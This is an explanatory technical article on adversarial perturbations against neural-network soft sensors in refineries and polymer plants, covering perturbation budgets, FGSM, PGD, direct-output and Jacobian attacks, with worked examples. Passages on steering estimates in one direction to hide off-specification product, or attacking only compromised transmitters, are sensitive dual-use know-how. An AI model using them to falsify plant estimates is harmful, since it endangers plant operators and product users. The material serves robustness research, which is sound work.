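# Gradient-based adversarial perturbations against neural network soft sensors

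## Soft sensors and what counts as a small perturbation

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quality variable, such as a product's concentration or a polymer's melt index, from routine plant measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flows. The quality variable determines whether the product meets its specification, but measuring it usually requires slow laboratory analysis. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) ranks soft sensing as the most widely adopted use of machine learning in the process industries and lists refineries, steelworks, polymer plants and cement works as the main users.

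Many soft sensors are linear statistical models, and a growing number are deep neural networks. Researchers first showed on image classifiers that a small, deliberately chosen change to a network's input can change its output drastically. The same technique works on networks that estimate a number, so an attacker who can alter plant readings could use it to push a soft sensor's estimate away from the truth. How far the estimate moves depends on the model and on how large a change to the readings counts as small. That limit is harder to set for a reactor than for a photograph.

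### Why plants estimate what they could measure

The main quality variable in a polypropylene reactor is the melt index, or melt flow rate, which is the mass of molten polymer that a weighted piston pushes through a narrow die in ten minutes. The standard test, ISO's *Plastics — Determination of the melt mass-flow rate (MFR)* (2022), prescribes a die 8 mm long with a bore of 2.095 mm. Short polymer chains flow easily and give a high index. Operators control the index mostly with hydrogen, which stops chains from growing.

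The test takes at most 25 minutes from loading the sample to the last measurement, including five minutes of heating. But someone has to take the sample to a laboratory first, and *A Soft Sensor Method with Uncertainty-Awareness and Self-Explanation* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval of two to eight hours between results. Temperature and flow readings arrive every few seconds (*The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice*, 2022). At one reading every five seconds, 1,440 sets of readings arrive during a two-hour gap between laboratory results. A reactor that drifts out of specification early in that gap keeps making unsaleable polymer until the next result.

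A soft sensor fills the gap by estimating the laboratory value from process readings. The one that Tong and colleagues studied takes seven inputs: the hydrogen ratio, the hydrogen and propylene flows, the reactor's pressure, temperature and bed level, and a flow of recycled gas. Engineers fit such a model to past laboratory values, each paired with the readings from the time when the sampled polymer left the reactor. The recorded times may need correcting first. In *Cyber-Physical LPG Debutanizer Distillation Columns*, Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2021) had to move laboratory timestamps back by four to five hours to match the sensor data. They studied a debutanizer, a distillation column that removes pentane from liquefied petroleum gas, at a Turkish refinery where laboratory analyses take up to several hours and are not run every day.

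Operators and control systems act on the estimate, so an attacker might want to falsify it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, describe the likely route. They note that control systems increasingly connect to corporate and public networks, where an intruder can intercept the data on its way to the model. At first the attack changes only the data that reach the soft sensor, not the process. The harm follows when somebody cuts a feed or lowers a temperature in response to the false estimate.

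### Scaling the inputs

Plant readings come in incompatible units. A pressure of 7 and a flow of 20,000 would enter a model with wildly different weight, so engineers scale every input first. One common method maps the lowest value in the training data to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$x_i = \frac{\text{reading}_i - \text{min}_i}{\text{max}_i - \text{min}_i}$$

Guo and colleagues scale this way. Chemometricians, who apply statistics to chemical data, tend to prefer autoscaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In *Reactor-Grade Non-Additive Polypropylene Architecture Defines the Physicochemical Limits of Melt Flow Index*, Hernández-Fernández and Lopez-Martinez (2026) autoscaled the inputs of their melt-index models for 425 production runs to keep inputs with large numerical values from dominating the fit.

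The choice of scaling affects the size of any attack, because the limit on the perturbation applies to the scaled inputs. In the first of the two debutanizer units that Rožanec and colleagues describe, the pressure readings run from 6.54 to 8.32 kg/cm², with a standard deviation of 0.29. A change of 0.05 in the scaled input means 0.089 kg/cm² under min-max scaling and 0.015 under autoscaling, a sixfold difference. Two experiments that both use a limit of 0.05 may therefore have tested quite different attacks.

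### Three kinds of model

Engineers have tried all three model classes below on polypropylene plants. *Temporally Validated and Laboratory-Reconciled Soft Sensing of Xylene-Soluble Fraction* (Hernández-Fernández, 2026) lists partial least squares for product grade changes, Gaussian processes for plants with several operating modes, and deep networks for the melt index. In the formulas, *x* is the vector of scaled inputs, *f(x)* is the estimate and *y* is the laboratory value.

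**Partial least squares (PLS)** is a linear method built for collinearity, the strong correlation among inputs that is normal in a plant. It forms a few latent variables, each a weighted combination of all the inputs, and chooses the weights so that each latent variable varies together with the quality variable as much as possible. It then regresses the quality variable on those few combinations. For centred inputs and *A* latent variables,

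$$t_a = r_a^{\top}x, \qquad f(x) = \bar{y} + \sum_{a=1}^{A} q_a t_a = \bar{y} + b^{\top}x$$

where the vectors *r* hold the weights and the numbers *q* are the regression coefficients. Everything collapses into the single regression vector *b*, with one coefficient per input. Cross-validation, in which the modeller repeatedly holds back part of the data as a test, usually sets *A*. Hernández-Fernández and Lopez-Martinez found that one latent variable was enough for one family of polypropylene, while families with a more complicated structure needed more.

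**Gaussian-process regression** keeps the training data and estimates by similarity. A kernel function *k* scores how alike two sets of readings are, and the estimate is a weighted sum of the new reading's similarity to each of the *n* training readings:

$$f(x) = \bar{y} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i), \qquad \alpha = (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}(y-\bar{y})$$

Here *K* is the table of similarities among the training readings and σ² is the variance of the noise in the laboratory values. A popular kernel is $k(x,x') = s^2\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, where *s* sets the scale of the output and the length ℓ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance. The method also gives a variance for each estimate. Hernández-Fernández and Lopez-Martinez cite this as the method's attraction for use in a plant, since a large variance is a sign that the readings lie outside the region where the model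 is reliable.

**A neural network** passes the inputs through layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function φ:

$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = \varphi(W_l h_{l-1} + c_l), \qquad f(x) = w^{\top}h_L + c$$

Training adjusts all the weights *W* and *w* and offsets *c* to reduce the error on past data. Guo and colleagues' network estimates a quality variable in silicon crystal growth from eight inputs. It has five hidden layers of 64, 48, 32, 16 and 10 units, and its φ keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. This gives the network 5,973 adjustable numbers, compared with nine for a linear model on the same inputs.

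### Attacks without a boundary to cross

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to the inputs that an attacker chooses in order to move the output as far as possible while keeping the change itself small:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lvert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rvert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The number ε is the perturbation budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can compute its input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the estimate with respect to each input, which gives the most damaging direction. Real attackers rarely know that much. Guo and colleagues observe that most published attacks on deep soft sensors are transfer attacks, computed on a substitute model and then applied to the real one. White-box access is still the better test of a model's sensitivity, because attacks computed on a poor substitute can make a sensitive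 model look robust.

Most of the theory of these attacks developed around classifiers, where an attack succeeds when the label changes. A soft sensor has no label, and if its input gradient is nonzero, any budget above zero allows some shift in its output. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (Nguyen and Raff, 2018) therefore treats the problem as one of numerical stability, or how much a function's output changes when its input changes. On this view, every model is vulnerable to some degree, and the useful question is how vulnerable a given model is.

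Some researchers use a threshold to decide whether an attack succeeded. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019), which attacks models that estimate a quantity from brain signals, defines success as an output at least *t* above the true value and searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) instead requires the output to move at least θ away from the model's own unaltered output. Unlike the second definition, the first counts the model's existing error toward the threshold, so an attack needs to shift the output less when the model already reads too high.

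A plant's product specifications may also provide a threshold for judging perturbations. Liquefied petroleum gas may contain at most 2% pentane, and 14 of the 167 laboratory samples from one of the debutanizer units exceeded that limit. Lowering an estimate by 0.4 percentage points would hide an off-specification product if the estimate fell from 2.3% to 1.9%, but would probably not affect any decisions if it fell from 0.7% to 0.3%.

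### Measuring the size of a perturbation

The most common budget uses the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single input:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i\lvert\delta_i\rvert \le \varepsilon$$

It lets the attacker move every input by the full ε at once. The L2 norm limits the ordinary straight-line length instead:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

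With eight inputs, moving each by 0.05 gives an L2 length of 0.14, while an L2 budget of 0.05 spread evenly allows only 0.018 per input. Neither norm measures how many readings the attacker has to falsify, which may be the main obstacle for someone who has broken into only one transmitter. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, reports that number separately.

Guo and colleagues use an L-infinity budget on inputs scaled to [0, 1]. Their attack takes twenty steps of 0.0025, so no input can change by more than 0.05, or 5% of its range. Rožanec and colleagues publish enough about their refinery data to convert that limit to physical units. The table shows the converted values for the first of their two refinery units.

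| Reading | Recorded range | 0.05 of the range | Width of the middle half of the readings | Typical instrument error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 6.54 to 8.32 kg/cm² | 0.089 kg/cm² (0.087 bar) | 0.32 kg/cm² | about 0.01 kg/cm² |
| Temperature | 0 to 89.7 °C | 4.5 °C | 3.0 °C | about 0.6 °C |

The conversion is sensitive to extreme readings, as the temperature row shows. Half of all the readings lie between 66.2 and 69.1 °C, so the minimum of 0 °C almost certainly comes from a shutdown or a dead sensor. That minimum widens the range and so raises the attacker's allowance to 4.5 °C, about one and a half times the interquartile range. If cleaning the data had raised the minimum to 60 °C, the same 0.05 would equal 1.5 °C. The pressure allowance, by contrast, is small relative to the column's normal variation. Rožanec and colleagues took a jump of more than 4% from the running average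 as a sign that operators had chosen a new set-point. Shifting a normal reading of 67 °C by 4.5 °C changes it by nearly 7%, while a shift of 0.089 kg/cm² changes the pressure reading by little more than 1%.

The last column uses general engineering figures because the refinery's own instrument data are not public. Manufacturers commonly quote an error of about 0.1% of span for pressure transmitters, or 0.01 kg/cm² on a span of 10. For platinum resistance thermometers, the international standard IEC 60751 allows the ordinary class B element an error of 0.3 °C plus 0.005 °C per degree of temperature, or 0.64 °C at 67 °C. Drift and poor installation add to both errors, but the budget of 0.05 is still about nine times the stated error for pressure and seven times for temperature. An attacker would need a budget of roughly 0.006 to keep false readings within the instruments' stated accuracy. A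 budget of 0.05 is small in the sense that each false reading could pass for an ordinary change in the process, though even this is doubtful for the temperature.

Readings that look ordinary one at a time can still be absurd together. Two thermometers on neighbouring trays of a column rise and fall in step, and an operator who saw one climb while the other dropped would suspect a fault. The L-infinity and L2 norms are blind to this. A covariance-weighted budget, also called a Mahalanobis budget, takes it into account:

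$$\sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta} \le \varepsilon$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs in normal operation. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) uses this form to generate perturbations that respect the correlations in the data, and notes that it reduces to the plain L2 budget when the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance.

Suppose two autoscaled readings have a correlation of 0.97. Raising both by 0.05 has a weighted size of 0.05. Raising one by 0.05 and lowering the other by the same amount has a weighted size of 0.41, eight times as much, though the two perturbations are the same size under either ordinary norm. Correlations this strong occur in practice. Hernández-Fernández and Lopez-Martinez, for example, reviewed input pairs for redundancy only when the correlation passed 0.97.

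The effect grows with the number of inputs. *Operational Domains Governing Melt Flow Index Variability in Industrial Polypropylene Production* (Hernández-Fernández and López-Martínez, 2026) found that, for a single polypropylene grade, two combinations of 13 operating variables accounted for 86% of the variation. Normal operation therefore stays close to a low-dimensional subspace and varies little in the other eleven directions. An L-infinity budget still lets an attacker move the inputs in those directions, because it only limits the change to each input separately.

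A plant could also test where the altered reading lands instead of how far it moved. *TabAttackBench* measures the Mahalanobis distance from an altered input to the data as a whole and counts the input as an outlier when the distance exceeds the square root of a chi-squared critical value. For eight inputs and a 5% false-alarm rate, that threshold is 3.94. Process engineers know essentially the same check as Hotelling's T². It is a looser constraint than a covariance-weighted budget of the usual size, because a reading that starts near the centre of the data can move far before it raises an alarm. The chi-squared value also assumes that the data form one roughly Gaussian cluster. Data from a plant that makes several families of polypropylene form several clusters, as Hernández-Fernández and Lopez-Martinez found in their 425 runs, and a check based on a covariance matrix pooled over all of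 them would pass readings that fall in the gaps between clusters.

### Measuring the damage

On the output side, two quantities need separate names. The clean error is the soft sensor's error on unaltered inputs, *f(x) − y*. The estimate shift is what the attack adds, *f(x + δ) − f(x)*. Their sum is the error under attack. Studies usually report it as a mean absolute error (MAE), which Tong and colleagues write for *n* samples as

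$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert y_j-\hat{y}_j\rvert$$

with ŷ standing for the estimate, here the one on altered inputs.

This average can mislead because clean errors and shifts partly cancel. If two samples have clean errors of +0.1 and −0.1 and an attack shifts both estimates up by 0.05, the absolute errors become 0.15 and 0.05, and the MAE stays at 0.1. A shift of 0.3 raises the MAE to 0.3, an increase of only 0.2. An attacker who knew the true values could avoid the cancellation by pushing each estimate further in the direction of its existing error. In a running plant, the laboratory has not yet reported the true value, so a test that lets the attacker use it overstates the threat.

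Ratios are worse for comparing models. If an attack raises one model's MAE from 0.02 to 0.10 and another's from 0.20 to 0.28, the first model's error grows fivefold and the second's by 40%, although the attack added 0.08 to both. Since deep soft sensors often have the lower clean error, a ratio tends to make them look more fragile than PLS even when the shifts are equal. The output's scale also matters. The melt-index models for the 425 production runs estimate the base-10 logarithm of the index, so a seemingly small shift of 0.05 is a 12% change in the index.

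Whether a given shift matters depends partly on how well the laboratory knows the true value. For the melt index, this is not fully settled. ISO says that the general precision of its test is unknown, but cites earlier data that suggested a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) of about 5% within a laboratory and 10% between laboratories. It also reports a 2007 comparison of eight laboratories on one free-flowing polypropylene. The repeatability limit, which the difference between two results from the same laboratory should exceed only about one time in twenty, was 6.2%. The corresponding limit between laboratories was 20.8%. Maurey and Guttman (1990), in *Studies on the Melt Flow Rate of the SRM 1474*, measured a reference polyethylene thirty times on one instrument at the US standards institute NIST and obtained a standard deviation of 0.74%. They still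 put the overall error at 9%, mostly because instruments and operators differ.

The product in the single-grade study had an average melt index of 3.03 g/10 min over 61 samples, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 6.2% limit then corresponds to 0.19 g/10 min, if a figure from a much runnier material applies to this one. The older 5% variation implies a limit of 14%, or 0.42 g/10 min, and NIST's scatter implies a limit of 0.06. At an ordinary plant, an estimate shift below about 0.2 would therefore be hard to tell from laboratory scatter in a single comparison, and it would also be within the product's normal variation. A shift above 0.6, the limit between laboratories, would be hard to attribute to measurement scatter.

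These limits apply to a single comparison between the estimate and the laboratory result. Averaging several comparisons makes it easier to detect an attack that always shifts the estimate in the same direction. Averaging sixteen cuts the random scatter to a quarter, so a steady shift of 0.15, which no single sample could reveal, would probably show. With one laboratory result every two to eight hours, collecting sixteen takes between 32 hours and just over five days.

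## How gradient attacks work on a regression model

Finding the largest shift in the estimate that a perturbation budget allows is a maximisation problem with no closed-form solution for most nonlinear models. Gradient attacks instead maximise the shift in a linear approximation of the model around the current readings. This approximation also gives a formula for predicting how far an attack can move the estimate without running the attack.

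### The first-order estimate shift

Write *g* for the input gradient ∇f(x). For a small perturbation δ,

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\;\approx\; g^{\top}\delta=\sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The sum is largest when every term is positive and as big as possible, so the attacker raises each input with a positive derivative by ε and lowers each input with a negative derivative by ε. Every input then contributes ε|gᵢ|:

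$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} g^{\top}\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i\lvert g_i\rvert=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$$

An L2 budget makes the attacker divide a fixed length among the inputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to the product of the two lengths, and the perturbation reaches that limit when it points along the gradient:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon} g^{\top}\delta=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2,\qquad \delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

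*Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) derives both results from one rule, which pairs a budget in the Lp norm with the gradient's Lq norm, where q = p/(p − 1). The rule also covers an L1 budget, which caps the total size of the changes across all inputs. With an L1 budget, the attacker changes only the input with the largest derivative.

For the same ε, the L-infinity shift is between 1 and √n times the L2 shift, where *n* is the number of inputs. With eight inputs, the factor is at most about 2.8. If the coefficients of a linear model have average magnitude *m*, an L-infinity perturbation can move the output by ε*mn*, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. A soft sensor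 with eight inputs has far fewer changes to add up. The shift also grows in proportion to *n* only if *m* stays the same as inputs are added, which it may not.

The budget can differ between inputs. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) bases it on instrument noise, using 1% for each entry in one sensor's time series and 0.1% for a second sensor. The first-order shift is then the sum of εᵢ|gᵢ|, so a precise instrument contributes little even if its gradient is large.

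Rearranging the formula shows that an attacker needs an L-infinity budget of roughly t/‖g‖₁ to move the estimate by *t*. Balda and colleagues derive the equivalent ratio for classifiers and propose its average over a dataset as a measure of robustness. The attack in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* finds the perturbation needed for a given shift by iterative optimisation rather than from a single gradient, and it can target estimates above or below the true value.

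### A worked example

Take a soft sensor with two autoscaled inputs,

$$f(a,b)=\tanh(2a-b)+0.5\,b$$

At a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the estimate is 0.341. The derivative of tanh(u) is 1 − tanh²(u), which is 0.915 at u = 0.3. The input gradient is therefore (2 × 0.915, −0.915 + 0.5), or (1.830, −0.415). Its L1 norm is 2.245 and its L2 norm is 1.877. The table gives the upward shift for a budget of 0.05 in each norm.

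| Norm of the budget | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Predicted shift | Actual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
| L2 | +0.049 | −0.011 | 0.094 | 0.090 |
| L1 | +0.050 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.089 |

The actual shifts are smaller than the formula predicts because tanh flattens as its argument grows. It steepens in the other direction, so lowering *a* and raising *b* by 0.05 moves the estimate down by 0.117, more than the formula predicts. The first-order shift is therefore an approximation, and the true worst case can exceed it.

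A guaranteed upper limit on the change in the estimate requires the steepest gradient anywhere within the budget, not just the gradient at the starting point. Nguyen and Raff express this limit using the Lipschitz constant *K*: the output changes by at most *K* times the change in the input. In the example, the L1 norm of the gradient never exceeds 2.433 within the budget, so no allowed perturbation can shift the estimate by more than 0.122. Finding this limit is quick for two inputs but hard for a deep network.

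### FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the L-infinity solution into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They wrote it for a general loss *J*, the quantity that training minimises and the attacker wants to increase:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, keeps only the sign of each element, and moves every input by ε in that direction. Backpropagation, also used to train the network, computes the gradient in a single pass, so the attack takes about as much computation as one training step on one sample.

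Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π stands for the projection, which brings the result back inside the budget. The attack runs as follows:

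1. Start at the true readings, or at a random point within the budget around them.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move each input by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Reset any input that has moved more than ε from its true reading to the nearest allowed value. If the scaled inputs must lie between 0 and 1, enforce that too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, or until the loss stops rising.

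For an L2 budget, step 2 moves along the normalised gradient, and step 3 scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε.

The step size and number of steps determine how much an attack can correct earlier steps in the wrong direction. Nguyen and Raff take ten steps of 0.025 with a budget of 0.1, so without projection an input could move two and a half times the budget. The fuel-injection attack uses the same proportions and raised the network's mean relative error from 6.61% to 43.88%. Guo and colleagues take twenty steps that add up to exactly their budget, so their attack needs no projection, but an input that starts in the wrong direction can no longer reach the opposite limit.

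PGD has an unfair advantage over FGSM if its steps add up to more than the budget and the projection is left out. In *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) present PGD without a projection and use the same ε for the whole FGSM step and for each PGD step. With *T* steps, PGD as printed can change a reading by up to *T* times as much as FGSM. They attribute PGD's greater damage to its iterative nature, but the larger perturbation may account for much of it.

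### Squared error ties the attack to the true value

Classifiers and regression models differ in what the loss gradient means. For a soft sensor the usual loss is the squared error, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,(f(x)-y)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The factor f(x) − y is the clean error, a single number. FGSM discards its size and keeps its sign, so the attack becomes

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big)$$

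The attack pushes the model's estimate further in the direction of its existing error. In the worked example, if the laboratory value is 0.30, the attack increases the error from +0.041 to +0.147. If the laboratory value is 0.40, the error goes from −0.059 to −0.176. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) gives the same dependence on the true value for linear regression, where one FGSM step is exactly the optimal attack.

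Squared-error FGSM suits a researcher who wants the largest possible error on a test set, but it is a poor choice for someone attacking a plant. An attacker who wants to hide off-specification product has to push the estimate in one particular direction, and the method does so only on samples where the model already errs in that direction. The attacker would also need a laboratory value that is not yet available.

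The rule can give the wrong direction even when the goal is only to maximise error. Suppose the laboratory value in the example is 0.34. The model's prediction is 0.001 too high, so the attack pushes it upward and produces an error of 0.107. Pushing it downward would have produced an error of 0.116. When the clean error is small, its sign is almost no guide to which direction is more damaging.

If the model's own estimate replaces the missing laboratory value in the loss, FGSM returns the readings unchanged. The loss becomes (f(x + δ) − f(x))², which has its minimum of zero at δ = 0, so the gradient there and its sign are both zero. PGD also fails if it starts from the true readings, because every step has length zero. A tester who overlooks this would wrongly conclude that the soft sensor is perfectly robust.

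Balda and colleagues identified this problem and gave two ways around it. One is to start from a random point η within the budget, where the gradient is 2(f(x + η) − f(x))∇f(x + η). For a model with a single output, this gives the right direction, but the sign depends on whether the random point raised or lowered the estimate. In the worked example, runs would end near either +0.106 or −0.117. The other way is to linearise the model before squaring the difference, which leads to the Jacobian attack described below.

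Guo and colleagues replace the laboratory value with the estimate from a physical model of the process. The two models' estimates usually differ, so the gradient does not vanish. Their objective moves the soft sensor's estimate towards the physical model's, with a small penalty that grows as the two approach each other. This should produce false estimates that look plausible. The attack does not maximize the shift, so the resulting error may understate how sensitive the soft sensor is.

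### Attacking the estimate directly

A simpler solution is to drop the loss altogether. Kong and Ge (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors*, tested existing attacks on soft sensors, analysed their deficiencies and proposed attacking the output directly. In its most basic form, the attacker takes the gradient of the estimate itself:

$$x'=x\pm\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla f(x)\big)$$

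The plus sign raises the estimate and the minus sign lowers it. The attack needs no laboratory value, and its gradient is nonzero wherever the estimate changes with the inputs. The corresponding PGD attack replaces ∇J with ∇f or −∇f and leaves everything else unchanged.

Single-step squared-error FGSM always produces one of these two perturbations, and the sign of the model's error on the clean input determines which one. The direct attack differs only in letting the attacker choose. A researcher who runs the direct attack in both directions and keeps the larger shift in the estimate will therefore always find a shift at least as large as the one squared-error FGSM produces.

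Control over the direction also matters in practice. Kong and Ge argue that their attacks are better concealed than earlier ones and more likely to trick technicians into wrong operations. An attack that follows the clean error would push some estimates up and others down, and an operator might well conclude that the model is faulty. A steady push in one direction looks more like a real change in the process. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models* makes a related point for a simpler model.

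In that 2025 analysis of attacks on a linear model of signal loss in 5G networks, the attacker controls the direction of the error by changing the signs in the FGSM step.

Researchers still use the iterative version of Kong and Ge's attack as a benchmark. Kong and Ge tried it on an ammonia synthesis process, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it among four attacks on a soft sensor that estimates a rotor's thermal deformation.

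### The Jacobian attack

*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) solves the first-order problem for networks with any number of outputs and for several norms. The solution uses the Jacobian *J*, a matrix with one row of derivatives for each output. For a soft sensor with one quality variable, *J* is the input gradient written as a row.

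Their budget includes a weighting matrix Σ, typically the covariance matrix of the inputs:

$$\lVert\Sigma^{-1/2}\delta\rVert_p\le\varepsilon$$

With p = 2 this is the Mahalanobis budget. If Σ is diagonal, it only scales each input by its standard deviation. The attack has four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current readings by backpropagation.
2. Find the vector *u* of size 1 for which JΣ^{1/2}u is largest.
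3. Convert it into a change in the readings, δ = εΣ^{1/2}u.
4. Run the network on both x + δ and x − δ, and keep whichever output lies further from the true value. If the true value is unavailable, use the model's unaltered output instead.

Step 4 is necessary because the linear approximation gives the same absolute shift in both directions. The step requires two evaluations of the network and avoids the mistake that occurred with squared-error FGSM when the laboratory value was 0.34.

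The solution to step 2 depends on the norms. If L2 measures both the inputs and the outputs, *u* is the leading singular vector of JΣ^{1/2}, the direction that the matrix stretches most. If both norms are L-infinity, the attacker finds the row with the largest sum of absolute values and takes its signs. An L1 budget puts everything into one element of *u*. Some combinations are much harder: Balda and colleagues note that an L-infinity budget with an L2 measure of several outputs makes the problem NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. With one output this difficulty disappears, because every output norm is then just the absolute value. The L2 solution becomes

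$$\delta=\pm\,\varepsilon\,\frac{\Sigma g}{\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}},\qquad \text{shift}\approx\varepsilon\sqrt{g^{\top}\Sigma g}$$

and for an L-infinity budget the predicted shift is ε‖Σ^{1/2}g‖₁.

The covariance can change the attack considerably. Suppose the two inputs in the worked example have a correlation of 0.9. The plain L2 attack raised *a* and lowered *b*, which rarely happens in such a plant. The weighted attack with ε = 0.05 raises *a* by 0.050 and *b* by 0.042, although raising *b* on its own lowers the estimate. The predicted shift falls from 0.094 to 0.073, and the actual shift is 0.072. With a correlation of −0.9, the predicted shift would rise to 0.111. Weighting by covariance therefore weakens the attack only if the model is most sensitive in directions where the plant rarely varies.

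The method can also attack a chosen subset of inputs, which suits an intruder who controls only some of the transmitters. Gupta and colleagues set the other inputs' contributions to zero before solving the problem, and point out that deleting them afterwards would be suboptimal. In the example with a plain L2 budget of 0.05, deleting the change in *a* from the full solution leaves a change of only −0.011 in *b*, which shifts the estimate by 0.005. An attack designed for *b* alone uses the whole budget and shifts the estimate by 0.020.

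Finally, Gupta and colleagues tried to improve the linear solution by using it as the starting point for a projected-gradient search. In their tests with the L2 output norm, they report only a "marginal improvement" and give no figures. This suggests that the linear solution was already close to a local maximum for their fully connected networks. Because the search started from a single point, it could have missed a larger output shift elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

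### When more steps help

If each derivative keeps the same sign throughout the budget, one FGSM step on the estimate finds the exact maximum, even when the model is nonlinear. Under this condition, the estimate only rises or only falls as each input increases, so its maximum lies at the corner that FGSM picks. PGD can at best reach the same corner.

The worked example meets this condition at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.3. The derivative with respect to *b* changes from negative to positive once 2a − b exceeds 0.881. FGSM lowers *b* past that point and shifts the estimate up by 0.392. PGD with steps of 0.03 recomputes the gradient at each step, so it reverses direction on *b*. It shifts the estimate up by 0.419 after ten steps and 0.425 after twenty, which is the maximum upward shift to three decimals. But a single step chosen to lower the estimate shifts it by 0.678, so trying both directions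 matters much more here than taking more steps.

Nguyen and Raff compared the two attacks on six regression tasks, using networks with one hidden layer and an L-infinity budget of 0.1 for both attacks. The table gives the mean squared error of undefended networks under attack, averaged over six training runs.

| Quantity estimated | Inputs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
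| Murders per community | 101 | 2,010 | 2,010 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 384 | 516 | 522 |
| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.278 | 0.322 |
| Decay of a ship's compressor | 16 | 0.0172 | 0.0173 |
| Decay of a ship's turbine | 16 | 0.0132 | 0.0132 |

The extra steps added about 1% or less on five tasks and 16% on the malware data, although the malware results varied by about as much between training runs. One step was practically enough on the two ship tasks, which are the closest to a soft sensor.

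Deeper networks can behave differently. When Balda and colleagues attacked a deep network that adds colour to grey images, repeated linearisation produced more than ten times the mean squared output error of a single step. Part of that gain may arise because their squared-error attack needs a random start. With thousands of outputs, the first step follows an arbitrary mixture of their gradients, which later steps correct. A soft sensor with one output does not have this problem.

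A network whose units set negative values to zero is made of many linear pieces, so the first-order formula is exact within each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an input and its FGSM counterpart lie on different pieces, and that the network is significantly more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Small steps are therefore most useful for deep networks and large perturbation budgets, where the gradient at the original input may be a poor estimate of the gradient at the edge of the budget.

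### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Any perturbation that an attack finds proves that a shift of that size is possible. Failing to find a larger shift is much weaker evidence that none exists, because PGD stops when no small move improves the result. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves that if the network is wide enough and the budget and steps are small enough, PGD ends close to a local optimum with high probability, though this may not be the best one. Haldar and Song show that an idealised version of PGD with infinitely small steps can also stop at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions still increase the objective.

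The best evidence that it rarely matters which local maximum a gradient attack reaches comes from image classifiers. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The runs ended at many separate maxima with nearly the same loss and no extreme outliers. They acknowledged that isolated, much larger maxima could exist, but concluded that methods using only gradients are unlikely to find them. The same may not hold for a soft sensor, which has a different loss and far fewer inputs.

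PGD fell short in some regression experiments. When Nguyen and Raff trained their malware networks with a penalty on the gradient, PGD produced a mean squared error of 0.157 and FGSM produced 0.169. The FGSM perturbations were within PGD's budget, so PGD must have missed stronger perturbations on at least some inputs. *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time Series Regression* used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to attack models of NASA's jet-engine data more effectively than both FGSM and PGD.

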